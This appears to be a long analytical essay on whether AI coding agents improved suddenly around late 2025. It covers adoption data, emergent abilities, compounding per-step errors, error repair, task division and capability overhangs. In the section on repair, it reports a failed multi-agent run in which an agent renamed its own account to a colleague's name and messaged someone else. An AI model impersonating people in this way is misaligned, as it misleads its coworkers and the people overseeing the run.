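The closest thing to a ChatGPT moment for agents came when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within weeks. Many experienced programmers then reported that coding agents had gone from erratic to dependable. Andrej Karpathy, who had been a sceptic in October, wrote in February 2026 that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Karpathy on Claude Code*, erdscribe's summary of one of his posts, reports that he did about 80% of his programming by hand (with autocomplete) in November and that the proportions had flipped by December.

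Willison collected several similar stories from others. Paul Ford, who used to run a software firm, wrote in the New York Times that Anthropic's agent Claude Code "suddenly got much better" in November. He estimated that he could now use his spare time to do a data-conversion job for which he would once have charged $350,000. Max Woolf, who had doubted coding agents, tried to make the new models fail by giving them jobs that would have taken him months. He couldn't, and called them an order of magnitude better than those of a few months earlier. Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatres, had dismissed every earlier version he tried. In January he used Claude Code to build a polished lighting program, for an audience of three people, in a few days.

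These are first-hand accounts by people with the skill to judge, and several of them did not want to be impressed. But most compare the new agents with their memory of the old ones. Ashworth had checked on them only occasionally, so even steady improvement would have looked like a jump to him. People who knew AI mainly from chatbots had even less chance to see agents improving. Brockman concedes that someone who uses a chatbot in place of a search engine may not notice when the model gets smarter.

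Willison made a more direct comparison almost by accident. He writes in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025) that he had early access to Opus 4.5 and spent two days using it to rework one of his programs, changing 39 files. His access ended on the Sunday evening before he had finished, so he went back to the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept working at the same pace. He did not doubt that Opus 4.5 was better, but he could not point to anything in his own work that showed it. Six weeks later he too was calling November an inflection point. His explanation was that the models had become "incrementally better" and had crossed an invisible line beyond which many harder coding problems became possible.

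One weekend on one project cannot settle the matter. The work may have been too easy to separate the two models, as Willison suspected, and Woolf, who set harder tasks, saw a large difference. In other accounts, the change took longer. Luu was already using agents heavily by mid-to-late 2025. A contributor to John D. Cook's blog, in *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, noticed one improvement in the summer and another in December and January, and guessed that agents' share of the coding effort had risen from 20% in August to about 60%. *November Inflection* (2026), on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes how its writer stopped writing code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades, without realising it at the time.

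Use of coding agents grew fast, and this growth began before the winter. The agents often leave traces in a project, such as configuration files or a credit as co-author of a commit (a saved set of changes). *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15–19% of projects on GitHub had such traces by mid-October 2025, when the share was already growing steeply. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes and Matricon, 2026) estimates the share at 22–29% in a sample of 128,018 projects.

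The change was much larger in new projects. In *Agentic Very Much!* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues examined 12,794 projects started after late August 2025. By early April 2026, about 72% of them had traces of agents, compared with 26% of older projects. Agents typically accounted for close to 30% of commits in the new projects that used them, and about 10% in the older ones.

The ages of the new projects give a rough idea of timing. The share with agent files rises with each younger group, from 44% of projects about six months old to 72% of the youngest. The biggest difference between neighbouring groups, ten percentage points, falls in early 2026, a month or more after the model releases. This suggests a steep climb with no sudden break in November or December, but the sample probably exaggerates the climb. It includes only projects with at least 100 commits, and a project that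 reaches that number in a few weeks is more likely to have had an agent's help. Many of the new projects are also tools for coding agents, whose makers are the people most likely to use them.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) uses data from Claude Code customers to measure how long the agent works before it stops or someone interrupts it. Half of these turns last less than about 45 seconds, and that barely changed. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas Anthropic would have expected a sharp rise with each release if ability alone were driving it. The company concludes that its models could already handle more independence than people gave them. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled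 by mid-February. Turn length is a poor measure of ability, because a better model may finish the same job sooner, but the smooth growth suggests that users did not all change how they worked in the week of a launch.

Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Gains like these could explain why the change felt sudden to individuals. A programmer will hand over a job when explaining it and correcting the result takes less time than doing it by hand. Once a small reduction in correction makes that true, the programmer may hand over most jobs of that kind within days. Programmers differ in their work and their patience, so they reach that point in different months, and total use climbs steeply rather than jumping all at once.

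On this evidence, usefulness jumped for many individual programmers that winter, and use rose very quickly. The case for a jump in ability is weaker. The one direct comparison showed no clear difference, and the strongest claims come from people comparing from memory, which is a less reliable guide to ability than test results for the same agents.

Any change that winter was mainly in programming. Software engineering made up nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's API in early 2026, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Agents may since have become usable for more kinds of work. Brockman said at the launch of OpenAI's Astra model in 2026 that its ability to operate a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard had "crossed the threshold" for him. That ability would let agents use programs that have no API, so people could try them on many more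 jobs at once, including jobs where no test suite catches the mistakes.

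## How smooth improvement can become sudden success on a task

A language model that gets slightly better at every part of a job can go from failing the whole job to finishing it within one or two releases, because on many jobs a nearly right answer counts as a failure. Researchers first debated this effect, which they called emergence, in models answering short test questions. It also applies to agents that must complete hundreds of steps.

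### Emergent abilities

As developers give models more parameters, training text and computing power, their average error at predicting text falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Performance on a single task can improve much more abruptly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives three examples. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion version was right 8% of the time and the 175-billion version 80%. DeepMind's Gopher did little better than guessing on MMLU at every size below 6 billion parameters, but scored 60% at 280 billion. Among Google models that write short programs, the share of programs that worked barely changed over a hundredfold increase in model size, then rose from 6% to 13% when the size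 next doubled. The paper compares this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for a season.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "emergent" for abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper lists dozens of such tasks and some techniques. For example, asking a model to write out intermediate steps worked better than asking for a direct answer only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more.

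Scores on a task that stay flat as models grow may still rise with larger models. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given a single example. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and proposed a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and 540 billion parameters.

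*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced many of these jumps to how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰. A model that gets 50% of tokens right then scores about 0.1%, one that gets 90% right scores about 35%, and one that gets 99% right scores about 90%. Raising per-token accuracy from 90% to 99% therefore adds more to the score than raising it from 50% to 90%.

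The three researchers tested this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only fully correct answers, ability seemed to appear suddenly in the largest model. When they counted how many tokens in the same answers needed changing, performance improved smoothly with size. They also wrote many more test questions and found that even the small models got a few fully right, more often than chance would allow. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match. The other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model ranks the right option first, so a slight shift in probabilities can change the score from zero to one. For one family of Google models, the jumps disappeared when the researchers scored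 the probabilities the models gave to the options.

This account makes the GPT-3 addition figures less surprising. If a sum has three digits and the model gets each right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. Accuracy per digit would then have improved quickly over a thirtyfold increase in model size, but from a starting point well above zero.

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier and thought it incomplete. They also saw jumps on classification tasks, where an answer is a single choice and small errors cannot multiply. On six emergent tasks, they measured the probability that models assigned to the right answers. This probability rose with size even among small models that scored near chance, but they could not use it to predict the size at which the score would rise sharply. Quanta Magazine reported that other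 scientists also did not think the 2023 work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

A more practical objection is that people often need exact success. A phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, and a program with one misplaced bracket may not run. The jump from useless to useful is therefore real for the user, even if accuracy per token improves smoothly. People may see the jump coming, but only if they measure partial credit. A smooth curve of performance against model size also doesn't guarantee smooth progress over time. Developers have often made a new model many times larger than the last, so a single release can cross the whole steep part of the curve.

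### Predicting when a skill will appear

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto suspected that some curves seemed to jump only because they had so few points. A developer usually trains three to five sizes of a model, so a steep but smooth rise can fall between two of them. They pooled 77 base models from 21 families and described each by its scores on eight standard tests. They fitted S-shaped curves to the results of the 47 models that used the least computing power and tried to predict the results of the other 30.

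They chose four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list, among them unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. On all four, the supposed jump was a smooth curve. They could often use models that scored only slightly above chance to predict where the curve would turn upwards. Predictions from computing power alone were much worse, because some developers get far more ability than others out of the same computing power. The curves, published in May 2024, also fitted twenty models released or collected over the next four months.

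The same method worked on agents. The researchers set aside the top tenth of models on two collections of agent tasks, including GPT-4, and accurately predicted their scores from models weaker than GPT-3.5. Programming skill contributed heavily to the prediction. This is good evidence that agent skills grow out of general ability instead of arriving separately. But the method needs a model's results on standard tests to predict how well it will perform as an agent, and it cannot predict when such a model will exist. It also needs some models that have begun to succeed, and it was tested on agent tasks from 2024, which were much shorter than those that matter now.

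Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when a skill would appear during the training of a single model. The method uses an internal change in the network that is known to come before the skill. In 80 training runs, this change typically came about 84% of the way to the skill's appearance, so Howe multiplied its time by 1.19 to get the forecast. Howe recorded this rule before testing it on a kind of training run that had not been used to find it, and all five forecasts held. However, the models were small, and the method works only when the relevant internal change is already known. No one has identified such changes for managing a project or recovering from a bad plan.

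The dispute has narrowed but not ended. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), which takes a complex-systems view of the debate, notes that researchers use "emergence" both for sudden jumps in test scores and for any skill that nobody trained a model to have. Better scoring can remove the jumps without removing the untrained skills. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still describes abrupt gains on particular tasks as inherently unpredictable.

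### From tokens to steps

The success probabilities of an agent's steps multiply, as those of the tokens in an answer do. If each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier steps, and the agent cannot repair a failed step, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is therefore ln s / ln p. For a 50% chance of success, this is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999, so an improvement of 0.9 percentage points per step makes the feasible task ten times longer. When errors are rare, this length is approximately 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

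*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to explain how progress can seem to slow on short tests while agents improve quickly. To someone who asks one question at a time, a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes progress seem nearly over. The paper also shows that yearly gains in accuracy per step can shrink while the length of task an agent can complete keeps doubling.

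Because the chances of success at each step multiply, steady improvement in accuracy can produce a steep rise in an agent's success on a long job, but multiplication alone does not make that rise happen overnight. An agent has a 0.7% chance of finishing a 500-step job at 99% accuracy per step, 61% at 99.9% and 95% at 99.99%. To go from a 10% to a 90% chance on a job of any length, it must cut its error rate by a factor of about 22, or roughly four and a half halvings. If each halving takes seven months, the long-run doubling time of METR's time horizon, the rise takes about two and a half years. At four months per halving, it takes a year and a half. Someone who rejects an agent that fails half the time, but relies on one that succeeds 80% of the time, would change their mind within a year at the slower pace.

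### LeCun's argument that errors must accumulate

The AI researcher Yann LeCun drew a much gloomier conclusion from the same multiplication in 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Standard language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate each token from the tokens before it. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun granted that training can reduce e but said that removing the problem would require models that are not autoregressive. He was still calling autoregressive models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

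The mathematics is valid, but *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) lists three assumptions behind it: every token is equally likely to be wrong, errors are independent, and no error can be corrected. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the first and last. Most tokens in a text are easy or unimportant, and a few key ones determine whether the text goes wrong. Suppose a 100-token answer has ten key tokens with a 1% error rate each, and the other ninety have a 0.01% error rate. The whole answer is then correct about 90% of the time, compared with 37% if all 100 tokens had a 1% error rate. Models also routinely correct themselves partway through an answer, which LeCun's formula rules out.

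Even if all three assumptions held, "doomed" would be too strong. Real jobs have a finite length, so an agent only needs an error rate low enough for the length of the job. LeCun holds the error rate e fixed and lets the length n grow, while Sinha and colleagues let e fall from one model to the next and ask how large n can become. Recent models fit the second approach better, since the length of task they can finish has kept growing. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that accumulating errors would explain only why a model fails to carry out a plan. Whether training on text teaches a model to make good plans is a separate question.

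### Whether errors are independent

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in the first group, which had 32 billion parameters, was more likely than not to have made a mistake by turn 15. Larger models went more turns before making a mistake, even though the smaller ones had all the information they needed.

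Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers altered the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more wrong totals the record contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. A model that has learned to continue text in the most likely way may continue the pattern of its earlier mistakes. Making models larger did not fix this. Reasoning models did not have the problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

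The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six when it had to answer directly, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent, Claude 4 Sonnet would be about 99.95% accurate per step and GPT-5 about 99.99%, so a test of single steps would hardly separate two models whose limits differ fivefold. Letting a model write out its working, and training it to do so well, produced the gap of about four doublings between V3 and R1. A change of method can therefore bring a large jump in one narrow skill. But adding numbers from a list is much simpler than real work, and the researchers call success at it necessary but not sufficient.

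For longer and more realistic tasks, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord fitted the resulting curve to METR's results for 170 tasks and judged that it matched them about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two.

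The model predicts that the length of task an agent completes 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is within the margin of error. For 99% reliability, the predicted ratio is about one seventieth. If the length of task agents can complete doubles every seven months, they would reach 99% reliability on a given task about four years after they first succeeded half the time. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would allow. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% at twelve hours, but their success rate stayed above 20%.

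Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a curve with an extra number, k, that describes how the failure rate changes during a task. If k is 1, the rate is constant, and if k is lower, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, and his estimate for people is about 0.37. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour task, a constant failure rate implies that it would complete tasks of about 35 minutes 99% of the time. With a k of 0.6, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about two minutes. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a task length twenty times as long for 99% success, so nobody yet knows how far agents are from very high reliability.

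The failure rate measured across tasks can fall with task length even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they work through any one task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with 90% success in the first hour, and half are hard, with 20%, and that both kinds have constant failure rates. Average success is 55% at one hour. A single constant failure rate would then predict 30% at two hours, but the true average is about 43%, because nearly all the successes are now on easy tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's can't be used to distinguish such a mixture from a real decline within tasks, and that they are compatible even with a failure rate that rises during each task.

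Zhao then tested directly whether a step gets harder when it is part of a longer task. A small reasoning model did a chain of calculations, each using the previous result. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. A second model's success rate on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. Much of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. The result is evidence against treating a long task as a short one repeated, although these were not agent tasks.

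### Repair

An agent that runs a test and reads the error message can undo a mistake. If it repairs a share r of its errors before they do any damage, only the remaining share, 1 − r, counts in the formula. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent that repairs nothing has even odds of completing 69 steps. With the same odds, it can complete about 99 steps if it repairs 30% of its errors and 693 if it repairs 90%, which has the same effect as making 90% fewer errors.

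Current agents often fail to recover from their mistakes. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 runs of agents working on software, computer use and biological data. After a first mistake, the agent still completed the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. A wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong, so errors cluster, contrary to the assumption that each step fails independently. Small models do worse. In *ReflectPO* (2026), agents running an 8-billion-parameter model recovered from about 19% of their wrong steps.

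Many of these losses happen because agents fail to look at the evidence. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In one run, an agent was supposed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. Instead, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The sample leaves out successful runs, so we can't tell from it how often agents do act on such evidence.

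Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on the feedback it gets from its environment. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because the software returned clear error messages. Agents operating a computer noticed more of their mistakes but stayed stuck. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated world in which agents gather food and build things, most agents eventually recovered when the simulation rejected an action. They did worse at remembering details from the instructions when no feedback showed that they had forgotten one.

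*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful baseline but not a confirmed law. It suggests that real runs tend either to go well or to derail completely, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. If so, progress could depend more on preventing or recovering from derailments than on making each step slightly more accurate. An agent that suddenly got better at noticing its own mistakes would improve on long tasks in many fields at once, so better error correction is a more plausible source of a general jump than better accuracy in any one skill. But the evidence that recovery depends on feedback suggests that the gain would be largest in fields like programming, where agents are already strongest, and small where mistakes stay hidden.

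### Dividing large projects

Another possible threshold is the length of task that agents can complete reliably. In March 2026 Cotra suggested that agents that consistently complete roughly 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. People cannot usefully split an hour of debugging one failing test among several workers, because each step depends on all the earlier ones. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, divides a little better, although its parts still affect each other. A month's work often benefits from a written plan and separate pieces, and people nearly always divide projects that take years. There may therefore be few year-long tasks that cannot be divided into shorter ones. A mathematician's year-long struggle with one conjecture might be an exception.

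If that is right, some agents could spend their working week dividing up a project while others carried out the pieces, with records good enough that no agent had to remember the whole project. The length of work that agents could complete would go from two weeks to no clear limit.

Cotra thinks dividing a large project into tasks for agents probably won't fully work. People on a large project rely on a shared sense of its purpose that no list of tasks captures. Dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers who lack that sense might take two months. She still expects the approach to work surprisingly well for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because agents cost little and can write far more plans and records than a human team would have the patience for.

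The reliability formula shows that an agent doing a long project in short pieces must complete each piece very reliably, unless someone catches its errors. A project that would take one person a year contains about 25 two-week pieces. If an agent has even odds of completing each piece correctly and nobody checks the results, the chance that all 25 are right is about one in 34 million. With a constant failure rate, an agent that completes two-week (80-hour) tasks 90% of the time would have even odds on tasks of more than 500 hours, but it would still get all 25 pieces right only about 7% of the time.

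The result changes if a perfect check follows each piece and agents redo whatever fails. A 50% success rate per piece then means an average of two attempts per piece. Zhao's experiment supports this on a small scale. When the model received the correct value after step 24 and did steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate fell back to about that of a short task. But in a real project, somebody has to know that the intermediate value is correct.

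Checks miss some errors, and the effect of these misses also compounds over many pieces. Suppose agents complete half of all pieces correctly and the check lets through 5% of the bad ones. Nearly 5% of accepted pieces are then faulty, and the whole project has no faults only about 30% of the time. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in long runs, and on software and computer tasks even the best model found it in less than a third of them. Deciding whether a run had failed was easier, but every model either missed too many failures or raised too many false alarms. A small model the team trained for this did better. When it chose among several attempts by the same agent, success on a set of computer tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, though on software tasks it rose only from 75.6% to 78.0%.

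Agents would therefore reach Cotra's threshold earliest on projects that software can check piece by piece, such as a compiler. A new product or business strategy may have no test until customers respond, and by then a mistake made in the first week can have affected everything built on it. Once agents are good enough at the pieces, they could become able to complete some large projects almost at once, while other projects would have to wait for better ways of checking the work.

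### Many thresholds together

Whether sudden success on separate tasks adds up to a general jump depends mostly on how the thresholds are spread. Suppose a test contains tasks from one minute to 1,000 hours long, with equal numbers in each doubling of length. That range covers about 16 doublings, so each time the agent's horizon doubles, its chance of success rises above 50% on roughly another 6% of the tasks. The average success rate therefore climbs steadily, even though success on each task rises steeply.

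The skills don't have to be independent for the average score across tasks to rise smoothly. They could all depend entirely on the main factor that Ruan and colleagues found behind most test scores, as long as different tasks needed different amounts of it.

Agents could become able to do many tasks at once if those tasks needed nearly the same level of ability. If half of all valuable tasks took between 30 and 60 hours, a single doubling of the agents' time horizon could raise their success rate on all of those tasks to at least 50%. Something similar happened on the bar exam, where human candidates' scores are so close together that a model's improvement moved it past many of them at once. Jobs vary much more than exam candidates do, in length, in how reliable the work must be and in how easily someone can check it. Steady improvement alone is therefore unlikely to bring a sudden jump across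 most fields, though people in a particular occupation may experience one. A jump across many fields at once would probably need an abrupt improvement in an ability that most long tasks require, such as noticing and repairing mistakes.

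## Unused ability and missing ingredients as sources of a general jump

A sudden jump in general problem-solving could come from ability that models already have but rarely show. Researchers call this unused ability an overhang, and a new way of using or training a model might release it all at once. The jump could also come from something today's models lack. If general reasoning depends on an ingredient that nobody has built yet, the first system to have it might improve in every field at the same time.

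### Building weak agents early

GPT-3's unused skill at answering questions was an overhang, and in April 2023 some people hoped AutoGPT would uncover another. AutoGPT's faults looked easy to fix, so better memory, prompts and tools might raise its ability in several large steps, even without a better model. Once such an agent can reliably finish subtasks of one size, it can combine them into larger ones, and then repeat the process.

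The same reasoning led to a safety argument for building agents while models were still weak, since developers were going to build them whatever anyone advised. If nobody had built an agent until models were good enough to do a month's work, the first simple loop might have produced a very capable agent within days. If people build agents with every generation of models, new abilities and dangers arrive in smaller steps, with time to react in between.

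The hope for large steps depended on GPT-4 having much more skill at long tasks than it showed, and AutoGPT's poor results on GAIA are evidence against that. The safety argument now has more support, because companies sell agents alongside their models, so a program around a model is unlikely to release years of unused ability. A new training method still could, and building agents early would not prevent that.

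### Gains measured as training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure how much such techniques add. They reviewed tools, prompts, scaffolding, methods of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Ten extra points on a mathematics test are not comparable to ten on a general-knowledge quiz, so they converted the improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computing power C reaches a certain score with the technique, and the same kind of model would need an estimated C′ to reach that score without it, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the technique helped as much on that test as training with five times the computing power.

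They ran no experiments of their own, and many of their figures are lower limits worked out from other papers. Toolformer, for example, is a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a translation system and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much computing power in training, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Toolformer hardly improved on translation, even with the translation system.

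| Technique | How it works | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Fine-tuning to use tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% of training compute |
| Chain of thought | Examples that show step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on several tests | Up to 10 times more to run |
| Verifier | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% of training compute; 200 times more to run |
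| LATS agent | A search over possible actions, guided by feedback | Over 10 on short programming problems | About 80 times more to run |
| InstructGPT | Fine-tuning on human examples and rankings | Over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.3% of training compute |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the computing power used in the original training. We can convert these gains into years of ordinary progress. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a 2024 essay in the *Situational Awareness* series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, estimates that developers were using about three times more computing power each year and that better algorithms made that power about three times as effective. Together, these increase effective computing power roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, a gain of 5 equals about eight months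 of progress on the tests where it applies, and a gain of 20 equals about 16 months. InstructGPT's gain on following instructions equals over three and a half years, but it applied only to that skill. Measured against the trend in test scores, the jumps would be smaller, because earlier techniques of the same sort have already contributed to the trend.

A general jump would require more than a high figure on one test. Many of these techniques help only with particular tasks, whereas extra pretraining improves a model at almost everything. Davidson and colleagues did not know how much the techniques would add in combination. Their measure also doesn't work for many agents, because it compares an agent with a larger model that has no scaffold, and no bare language model can carry out a chemical synthesis or play Minecraft.

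They could give only a few figures for agents. LATS, running on GPT-3.5, beat an ordinarily prompted GPT-4 on a set of short programming problems. On a question-answering test, they put LATS's gain over a simpler agent at about 400, but they fitted this estimate to only two data points and call it very uncertain. Neither test resembles a job that takes a person several days.

Many of the techniques work only once a model is large enough, and chain of thought usually helps larger models more. An old technique can therefore start to work when a new model comes out, as the simple loop has in today's coding agents. In such cases the model's ability was the missing ingredient, so the timing of any jump depends on the models.

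### Aschenbrenner's case for removing limitations

Aschenbrenner calls the removal of a model's limitations "unhobbling". He compares GPT-4 to a clever employee who arrived five minutes ago and has not read any company documents. GPT-4 also had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer and mostly answered without working through the problem first. He expected developers to fix these faults by 2027 and turn chatbots into something like remote colleagues, perhaps with base models only somewhat better than GPT-4.

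He thought the largest untapped gains would come from longer thinking time. He estimated that GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, about as much as a person thinks in a few minutes. Millions of tokens would correspond to months of work. In the board game Hex, letting a program think about 16 times longer improves its play about as much as training it with ten times the computing power. If language models followed the same rule, thinking 10,000 times longer would improve them about as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute, which he compared to the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to check its work, make plans and try other approaches.

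The argument depends on that suggestion. If a model already has nearly all the skills for a long project, a little training can connect them and its ability will jump. If it lacks them, thinking for longer only gives it more chances to make mistakes. Situational Awareness concedes that the models of 2024 got stuck or went off course when they had to reason at length.

Later events support part of his case. In autumn 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model made from GPT-4o by reinforcement learning. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, o1 scored about 70%, while GPT-4 had scored about 50% that spring. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon reached similar results with R1, and the reinforcement learning may have cost it only about $1 million in computing power. An overhang would produce a large gain from so little training. But agents' time horizon did not jump from minutes to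 months. It was still only about an hour in early 2025, so most of the growth to a working week came after the first round of this training, over many models.

Aschenbrenner also explains why economic value might jump even if ability does not. A company that wants to use a half-capable agent must redesign its work around the agent's weaknesses, which takes months or years. A fully capable agent could join the company the way a new employee does. If agents improve faster than companies can reorganise, many companies will skip the half-capable agents and adopt the fully capable ones almost at once, which he compares to a sonic boom.

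The cost of checking could have a similar effect. Suppose a job costs $100 when a person does it, and $30 when an agent does it and a person checks all the work. As long as the checks are necessary, improving the agent hardly lowers the cost. Once the agent is reliable enough to work unchecked, the cost falls from $30 to almost nothing, even if its error rate has fallen only gradually. Both effects could make agents spread suddenly through the economy without a sudden jump in any measure of their abilities.

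The "sonic boom", a sudden jump in the economic value of agents, requires half-capable agents to be more trouble than they are worth. Programmers found such agents useful anyway, adopting them despite their flaws and correcting their mistakes. A jump is more plausible in work where errors are hard to see and one bad result is expensive, because companies have good reason to wait for better agents.

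### Whether scaffolding or training made agents work

Scaffolding helps a model use the abilities it already has, much as good management helps capable staff work together. Fine-tuning can teach the model new skills, like training on the job. A base model learned to imitate text, so it is very unlikely to also be the best possible model for an agent. We should therefore expect both scaffolding and fine-tuning to improve agents, and both have been found to help.

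Situational Awareness reports a METR test that was close to a controlled comparison, because every version used the same GPT-4 base model. On a set of agent tasks, the base model succeeded 5% of the time, and GPT-4 as fine-tuned for release succeeded 20% of the time. By mid-2024, better fine-tuning, tools and scaffolding had raised the success rate to nearly 40%. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for the first 15 points, and the other 20 or so came from an unknown mix of all three. Other results show that scaffolding can matter a great deal. On SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, GPT-4 alone solved about 2%, while agents such as Devin, an early commercial product, solved 14–23%.

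Scaffolding explains less of the later progress. The loop inside Codex is not much more elaborate than AutoGPT's, and StackBlitz's app-building product became possible when better models arrived. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, credits much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Training probably contributed more than scaffolding, although skill at using tools is useless to a model that has none.

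In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) denies that there was ever an overhang of this kind. He argues that if language models had even a little real agency, the crudest AutoGPT set-up of early 2023 would have brought it out, and developers would not have needed ever more elaborate scaffolds and training. METR's results count against his premise that a simple loop is enough to reveal an ability, because people kept finding better ways to use the same base model. He also wrote that software agents break down once a program becomes complex, which is hard to reconcile with the web browser and C compiler that agents had written by early 2026.

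His argument is stronger as a warning about the future. Developers have spent years searching for unused ability, with a great deal of money at stake, and each success leaves less to find. If changing only the scaffold of a widely used model, or giving it a little extra training, made it much better at long tasks in many unrelated fields, that would show that a large overhang remained. If such changes keep producing gains equal to a few months of progress, mostly in one field at a time, the remaining overhang is probably small.

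### General reasoning as a missing ingredient

The other argument is that models lack a key ingredient, and that adding it would cause the jump. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a world in which one key insight turns "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into "true intelligence". AI would go from far below human level to human level or beyond, with no gradual progress in between.

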